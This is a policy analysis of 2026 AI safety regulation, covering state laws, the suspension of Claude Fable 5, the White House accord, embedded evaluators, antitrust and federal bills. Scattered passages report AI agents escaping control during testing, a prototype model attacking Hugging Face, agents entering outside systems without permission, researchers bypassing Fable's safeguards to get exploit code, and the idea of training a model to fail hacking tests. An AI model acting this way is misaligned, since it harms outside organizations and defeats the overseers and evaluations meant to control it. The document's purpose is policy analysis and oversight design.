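Whether a company has complied with SB 53 can depend on how its own safety framework is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required for models with high cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but a company that writes its own standard has the best claim to know what the standard was supposed to mean.

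### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion, quoted the relevant passage and explained their reasoning.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 companies for each criterion would score 54%, so the typical company could triple its score by copying its competitors.

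| Area | What the framework should explain | Median | If a company copied the best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | How the company finds known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks | How much risk it accepts and how it measures risk | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Which safeguards it will use and how it checks them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |

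Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most had almost no process for finding dangers they hadn't already thought of, and their plans for preventing loss of control mainly described research they hoped to do. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits.

The percentages depend on the criteria used. Stelling and her co-authors worked at SaferAI, a safety organization, and built on a risk management framework that some of them had helped write. Aviation and nuclear companies have also had decades to develop their methods. And a document can be a poor guide to what a company does, because the company may run careful tests that it never promised.

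That last objection matters less under the state laws, because the attorney general can enforce a company's promises. If a framework says the company "may consider" pausing development, a company that briefly considers pausing and then continues has kept its promise. The researchers concluded that the frameworks were more useful for helping companies improve their own practices than for helping outsiders hold them accountable. Their scores predate SB 53 taking effect, so they provide a baseline for judging the law but can't show whether it has since improved the frameworks.

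### Companies that weakened their commitments

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would do this only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would announce the decision and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Even so, a company that bases its safeguards on what competitors do can end up following the least careful of them.

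Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It promised to publish regular risk reports instead. Amodei's complaint that fixed requirements consumed effort without addressing the largest risks is a reason to make such policies more flexible, but not a reason to drop the commitment to pause.

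Anthropic's argument about competitors is plausible, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none will promise to stop. A law could solve this by requiring the same precautions of every developer. The state laws don't, because they set no minimum level of safety that every framework must meet.

SB 53 might not have applied to Anthropic's change. The company had published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025 and described its older policy as voluntary. Keeping two documents lets a company experiment with ambitious promises in one without risking a fine, but the state may then be unable to enforce the promises the public has heard most about.

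### The case for starting with disclosure

The best defense of these laws is that governments don't yet know enough to write better ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that officials risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure gives them evidence while they decide. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, also calls mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

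Disclosure can also make it harder for companies to claim that a safeguard is impractical. If one developer publishes a workable method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, legislators can ask why other developers don't use it. The 54% score in the grading study suggests there is a good deal to borrow.

The evidence these laws produce will depend on what companies have to report. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries of serious incidents each year. Those summaries could understate the problem if attacks like the one in July don't qualify. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations, which may help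 the state learn what companies leave out.

No good public measurement of compliance costs exists. The cost is probably low for companies that already had frameworks. If a developer assigned 20 more people to the work at $500,000 each, the total of $10 million would be 2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.02% for one with $50 billion in sales. Illinois's audits will add to the cost, but nobody has paid for one yet.

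There is also no clear case of SB 53 delaying a model. This is unsurprising, because developers don't need permission to release a model and can publish the required report the same day. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it cited its own standards. The law hasn't driven investors away either. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August count cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies the law was written for. This is good evidence that a disclosure law can coexist with rapid growth, but weak evidence about the effects of a law that could block a release.

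### California's suit against OpenAI

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on November 16.

The suit relies on older laws that apply to every kind of business. The caption of *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two claims. Under the competition law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its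 agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. Under the nuisance law, it argues that unsafe testing endangers the public and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value.

The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" business practices, so prosecutors can use it to punish violations of other statutes. They could in principle add a violation of SB 53 to the case this way, but the main allegations don't depend on one. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. SB 53 punishes similar conduct, but only when a developer breaks promises in its published framework.

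In its complaint, the state writes that OpenAI disclosed more than 80 losses of control over its agents during testing. The state says the company then refused to provide details and answered the subpoenas largely with public material. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has cooperated with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

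The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two OpenAI defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to its practices. Such an order could bind OpenAI much more tightly than SB 53 does, because the company couldn't escape it by rewriting its framework. But a judge would set safety requirements for only one company, after the fact, and probably with less technical help than a regulator would have.

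California is already considering stronger rules. In September it passed two laws that regulate AI auditors and create a voluntary license for independent verification organizations, private bodies that audit developers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that developers still don't have to hire one, though an audit may reduce their legal liability. Newsom then ordered officials to speed up the program and consider placing these auditors inside frontier companies. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on November 18, two days after the suit, the state recommended legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. If the legislature agrees, California will have to decide how safe a model must be, which SB 53 left to the companies.

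## Review before release and the White House accord, without a federal law

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful public model three days after its release. Congress had passed no law on AI safety, so the government used an export control order. Its other tools that year were a voluntary program for sharing models early and a one-page accord.

### Thirty days of early access

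President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, directing several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out any mandatory license or permit.

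Lawyers told developers to take the invitation seriously. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the mechanisms it created, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies to consider scheduling releases to allow for the 30 days. The review could delay a release by less than 30 days. If a developer already spends three weeks on final tests and the government tests the model at the same time, a 30-day review adds nine days.

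The order covers little besides hacking, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

Staffing could also be a problem. CAISI, which was already testing models under voluntary agreements, has a budget of $15 million. *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), recommends at least $100 million a year. For comparison, the FDA spent $680 million on reviewing new drugs in 2008.

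### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

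On June 12 the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter.

Little public evidence supports the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has published nothing that contradicts it. Sexton notes that officials never explained the decision or what had changed by the time they reversed it.

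Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It promised government testers earlier access to its models, along with staff and computing power to help them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

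OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder restriction. The government let OpenAI release it first to a limited group of approved organizations, and the public had to wait about two weeks. De Mooy notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that officials had not published how they chose the organizations.

| Model or rule | Who had to wait | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All users | 19 days |
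| Mythos 5 | The first US organizations to regain access | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone outside the approved group | About 2 weeks |
| Covered models under the order | Trusted partners, then the public | Up to 30 days |

None of these delays comes close to stalling development. But Anthropic argued, probably correctly, that recalling every model with a narrow weakness like Fable's would "essentially halt" new releases, because no developer knows how to make safeguards impossible to bypass.

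The government applied that standard to only one company, which avoided stalling development but looked unfair. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and stayed on sale, and asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company's falling-out with the Pentagon. Nobody has shown that it was, but the government can't dispel the suspicion without publishing its reasons.

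The order was also much more forceful than anything in the state laws. If Fable was earning $20 million a day, a 19-day suspension cost Anthropic $380 million, while the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

### Whether secret criteria bind

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework for reviewing models. De Mooy writes that the White House decided to keep the framework secret and that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments.

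Secrecy's one advantage is that it makes rules harder to evade. Volkswagen could cheat on emissions tests because it knew how regulators would drive the car, and a developer that knows the questions on a hacking test could train its model to fail them. Lawyers also can't look for loopholes in a definition they can't read. Once the government acted in June, Anthropic couldn't escape by reinterpreting the rule, paying a fine or moving its users abroad. By that measure, the order was more binding than the EU's code or any state law.

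But a developer can't design a model to meet a limit it doesn't know. It might spend months on safeguards officials don't care about and neglect the one they do. A secret rule also doesn't bind officials, who can relax it for a company they like or tighten it for one they don't without anyone noticing. How strictly it binds developers then depends on what officials want on a given day.

De Mooy suggests publishing the threshold and keeping the test classified, as the American government did with its export rules for encryption when it published limits on the length of the secret key but kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy would also require written reasons, allow appeals, and let a developer release its model if the review period ran out without a decision, much as the 1938 drug law did. This deadline would prevent endless reviews but could lead to hurried ones, as drug-review deadlines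 may have done.

The companies want published rules too. Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a formal process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A published threshold would probably change their conduct more than case-by-case decisions do, because they would know what was required and could plan for it before training a model.

### The accord of September 29

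The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more dangers than the June order but has less force. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into systems.
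2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive everyone's reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer applies during training, so it would cover unreleased models like the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

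Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but as the National Law Review explains, it is not legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how to test a model or whether anyone has to publish the results.

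On December 3 the White House announced deadlines for the companies' commitments. Reuters reports that the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for settling the standards. That could be useful if the auditors help write the standards, but auditors who depend on the company for the job may find it awkward to demand strict ones.

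### Cato's defense and its weak point

The Cato Institute sees the accord as a promising way to regulate AI without stalling its development. Companies can change their controls as the technology changes, and can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something goes wrong, the audits could also help courts distinguish recklessness from an honest accident.

Cato thinks the accord also has some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can punish companies that break public promises. Breaking a promise to customers can count as a deceptive practice, even if no law required the promise. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the FTC has already opened a probe of AI labs.

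FTC enforcement would work best for simple promises. The FTC can easily prove that a company has hired no auditor by January, but proving that its controls were not "robust" would be much harder, because the accord doesn't define the word. For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, with fines only if the company violates the order. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model, lose the case a year or two later and pay no fine.

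Cato concedes several other gaps. A new developer that never signed the accord breaks no promise by ignoring it, and smaller companies had no say in rules that may one day apply to them. Nobody knows whether a good audit would protect a company from a government order like the one against Fable. Cato worries that this uncertainty gives the executive branch wide freedom to punish companies it dislikes.

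The accord's critics mostly object that it lets companies choose and pay the people who check them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between developers and evaluators, who have no uniform rules to rely on.

### How an AI audit would work

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest plan for such audits. It defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, using confidential information. The paper recommends that audits cover the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it, and a model's safety offers little assurance if thieves can copy it.

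Because some audits justify more confidence than others, they propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it involves | When it is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on what the company tells the auditor | Now, for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less trust in the company's statements, and a look at risks across the company | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
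| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | After further research |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | After further research |

Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch 95% of a model's attempts at sabotage. An auditor relying on the company might read the test report and question the staff who wrote it. With deeper access, the auditor could stage new attempts and search the logs for any the monitors missed. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to verify that the company hadn't altered the logs or hidden a second model, which nobody can yet do reliably.

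An AI audit also goes out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions that would void it, as a safety case should. A new model version could trigger another review, while auditors might examine at regular intervals things that change more slowly, such as how the company makes decisions.

The paper's plan would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, require auditors to disclose financial ties, and impose a waiting period before people move between a developer and its auditor. Many of its contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies and might gain from more demand for audits. But they want a separate body to inspect the auditors, which would make their work harder.

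### What changed after Enron

The model for that body came out of an accounting scandal. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen would have risked losing both fees if it had challenged Enron's accounts. It approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and gave independent directors, rather than managers, the job of hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can penalize them.

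Companies still pay their own auditors, and in 2023 PCAOB inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The accounting firm KPMG also tried to cheat on inspections by hiring people from the PCAOB, obtaining confidential lists of the audits to be inspected, and revising some of that work in advance. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case.

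An experiment in Gujarat, India, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors, provides better evidence on payment. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and sent other people to measure some of the pollution again. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

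The accord includes the independent board committee used in financial auditing but leaves out the inspectors and the limits on auditors' other business with their clients. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. US securities rules generally bar an accounting firm from auditing a company it is in business with. According to Tom's Guide, an open letter from a group of evaluators calls for a similar rule for AI.

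### Examiners who work inside banks

Anthropic prefers to compare embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The examiners can see almost everything, and their agency can order the bank to change. Banks pay fees that fund much of this work, but they can't choose or dismiss the examiners.

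Even so, examiners have missed or tolerated serious problems. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the Columbia professor David Beim, found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank's traders in London lost about $6.2 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warning signs.

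Finding a problem is also of little use unless someone forces the bank to fix it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023.

Who the examiner works for affects the result. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered the banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The researchers found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by one. State examiners seem to have worried more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources. An examiner from a government anxious to win an AI race might be lenient for a similar reason, without any corruption.

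### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has had six people working inside Anthropic since October. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legal advice or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for other companies.

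METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, but METR can tell the public whether it thinks the removals were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive than Anthropic's, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match them. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, whose work on sabotage forms part of OpenAI's safety cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's tests of model behavior, and Goodfire will examine what happens inside models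 during training.

In many cases OpenAI must also approve each team member, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organizations but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

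| Checker | Who chooses it | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a public company | Independent directors | The accounts and the records behind them | Refuse to approve the accounts |
| Examiner in a large bank | The government | Almost everything | Report to an agency that can order changes |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Most of what risk staff see | Publish, with narrow redactions |
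| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, data and records | Publish two reports, with redactions |

The evaluators' main power is to publish their findings, which bank examiners normally can't do because their reports are confidential. An unfavorable report could embarrass a developer, scare off customers and give prosecutors a lead. But neither METR nor Apollo can stop a release, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's reports can invite a different evaluator next time. A law could prevent that switching by having a public body assign evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment.

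The small size of review teams is another limit. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The Hugging Face investigation supports his argument. Its three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More reviewers would help, although 65 examiners weren't enough at JPMorgan.

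### Delays the companies chose

In its longest known interruption, OpenAI chose to stop training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) mentions that the company had already paused some work on models after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, so the September pause led to at least one lasting change.

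Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period and postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps toward legislation that would control the pace of development. He has also cited an earlier delay to Mythos as evidence that the company will give up revenue for safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were costly but thinks that in several of them other considerations left the company little choice.

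These pauses lasted about as long as the government's. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was shorter than Fable's 19-day one, but it affected training as well as use, so it may have delayed future models more. These pauses show that a developer can stop for a week or two and stay at the frontier, which weakens the claim that a short mandatory review would be ruinous.

These pauses are poor evidence that companies would stop for longer. OpenAI decided when to resume, and it complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. If all the developers paused together, each would lose much less to the others, but agreeing to slow down together may be illegal.

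### Why joint standards raise antitrust questions

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can delay its own model for any reason, but if four competitors agree to delay theirs, customers wait longer for better products and may pay more for the old ones, as they would under a cartel.

A concern for safety doesn't automatically excuse such an agreement. American engineers once had a rule against competing on price and argued that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. The Justice Department's 1969 suit against carmakers over pollution controls is a closer precedent, because AI companies could likewise agree on a weak standard and use it as an excuse for not doing more.

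On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The case looks weak if it rests only on public statements, because courts normally require evidence of an actual agreement, and people can favor the same policy without having made one. Private talks about how long to delay particular models would be much riskier.

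Eleven days later, the same companies promised in the accord to meet regularly and develop standards. Trump's signature doesn't protect them from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval from government officials gave no immunity to oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices. Sharing test methods or warning one another about a dangerous flaw would probably be lawful, since competitors in many industries write technical standards together. Agreeing on release dates or on limits to computing power would be harder to defend.

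Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable because they apply to different kinds of cooperation. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make companies more willing to share research, but it can't stop private plaintiffs from suing. A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would remove most of the antitrust risk, because the companies would not need an agreement with one another.

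## The federal bills of 2026

Several members of Congress want to replace the White House's mixture of voluntary promises and one-off orders with a law. By early December 2026, three of their proposals were detailed enough to compare: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ over how much danger justifies blocking a model and who has to prove it.

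Proposals for mandatory testing predate this year's incidents. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have made developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the FRONTIER Act, hoped in September for a House vote in December, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. But bills expire when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress.

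### What the proposals would do

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan's office, in *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out three tiers of developer, with revenue and AI spending counted over the previous three years:

| Tier | Who belongs in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
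| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verification organization |

Developers would write their own safety frameworks, as they do under the state laws, but the regulator would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. A violation could cost up to $1 million for each day it continued. Ignoring the framework for 90 days could cost $90 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of California's SB 53.

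The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An order based on a preliminary finding would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A developer that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

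In November, Trahan announced a revision that would let stronger state laws remain in force. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues call the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verification organizations would do the testing. In September, Schiff had also called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

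The SAFE AI Act goes further. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer wrote it with Republican Celeste Maloy, making it the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties. The government would set safety standards and station its own evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Those evaluators could have examined the unreleased prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which on its face would cover that attack. According to Jacobs's office, the bill also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

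Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of a catastrophe on the scale set out in the FRONTIER Act. Only cyberattacks, biological weapons and a developer's loss of control over its model would count as dangers. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend it.

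Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his proposals, which include risk assessments before training, embedded evaluators, mandatory safety thresholds and a waiting period before a powerful new model can help build its successor. If Anthropic now supports all of these, its October draft is out of date, and it should give Congress a new one.

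Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Their definition covers systems that match or exceed human thinking, as well as those capable of dominating people, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", according to the summary quoted by WLRN. The other proposals would let a developer continue if it met the standard, while this one would require it to stop at a fixed point. The ban's effectiveness would therefore depend almost entirely on whether officials can tell when a company is about to reach that point.

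| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests | What it takes to stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | The developer, above a federal minimum | A licensed private verifier | The Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | States could not add new duties |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | A licensed private verifier | The government finds the model dangerous | Survive |
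| MONITOR Act | The federal regulator | A licensed private verifier | The government withholds approval | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary finds the model unacceptably dangerous | Survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress, through duties to test and plan | The developer and registered evaluators | A judge agrees that a catastrophe is a near-term risk | Some would lose their force |
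| Sanders–Casar ban | Congress, through the definition of superintelligence | Not central to the proposal | The model counts as superintelligence | Not central to the proposal |

### Private verifiers with a government license

Dean Ball, who also worked with Ramakrishnan on regulating companies rather than models, proposed a version of licensed verification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license and supervise private bodies that certify developers, instead of writing technical rules itself. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

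The July FRONTIER Act keeps the licensed private bodies but makes the largest developers use them, and it offers no protection from lawsuits in return. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out the process:

1. An organization applies for a license with a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date.
2. The regulator grants the license only after finding that the organization is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
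3. A very large developer hires a licensed organization and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
4. The organization reports at least every six months, sending its report to the regulator and the developer at the same time.
5. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it refers the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Because the regulator and the developer receive each report at the same time, the developer can't pressure the verifier to soften a finished draft. Verifiers also have a good reason to report problems in writing. The regulator must revoke a verifier's license if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier shows that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

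But the developer still chooses the verifier. Suppose a strict report gives the verifier a 20% chance of losing a client worth $10 million, an expected cost of $2 million. If the verifier's license is worth $50 million, the threat of revocation outweighs that cost only if leniency creates more than a 4% chance of losing the license. The chance might never get that high if the regulator rarely rechecked the verifier's work. Having the regulator assign verifiers would remove the conflict of interest more reliably.

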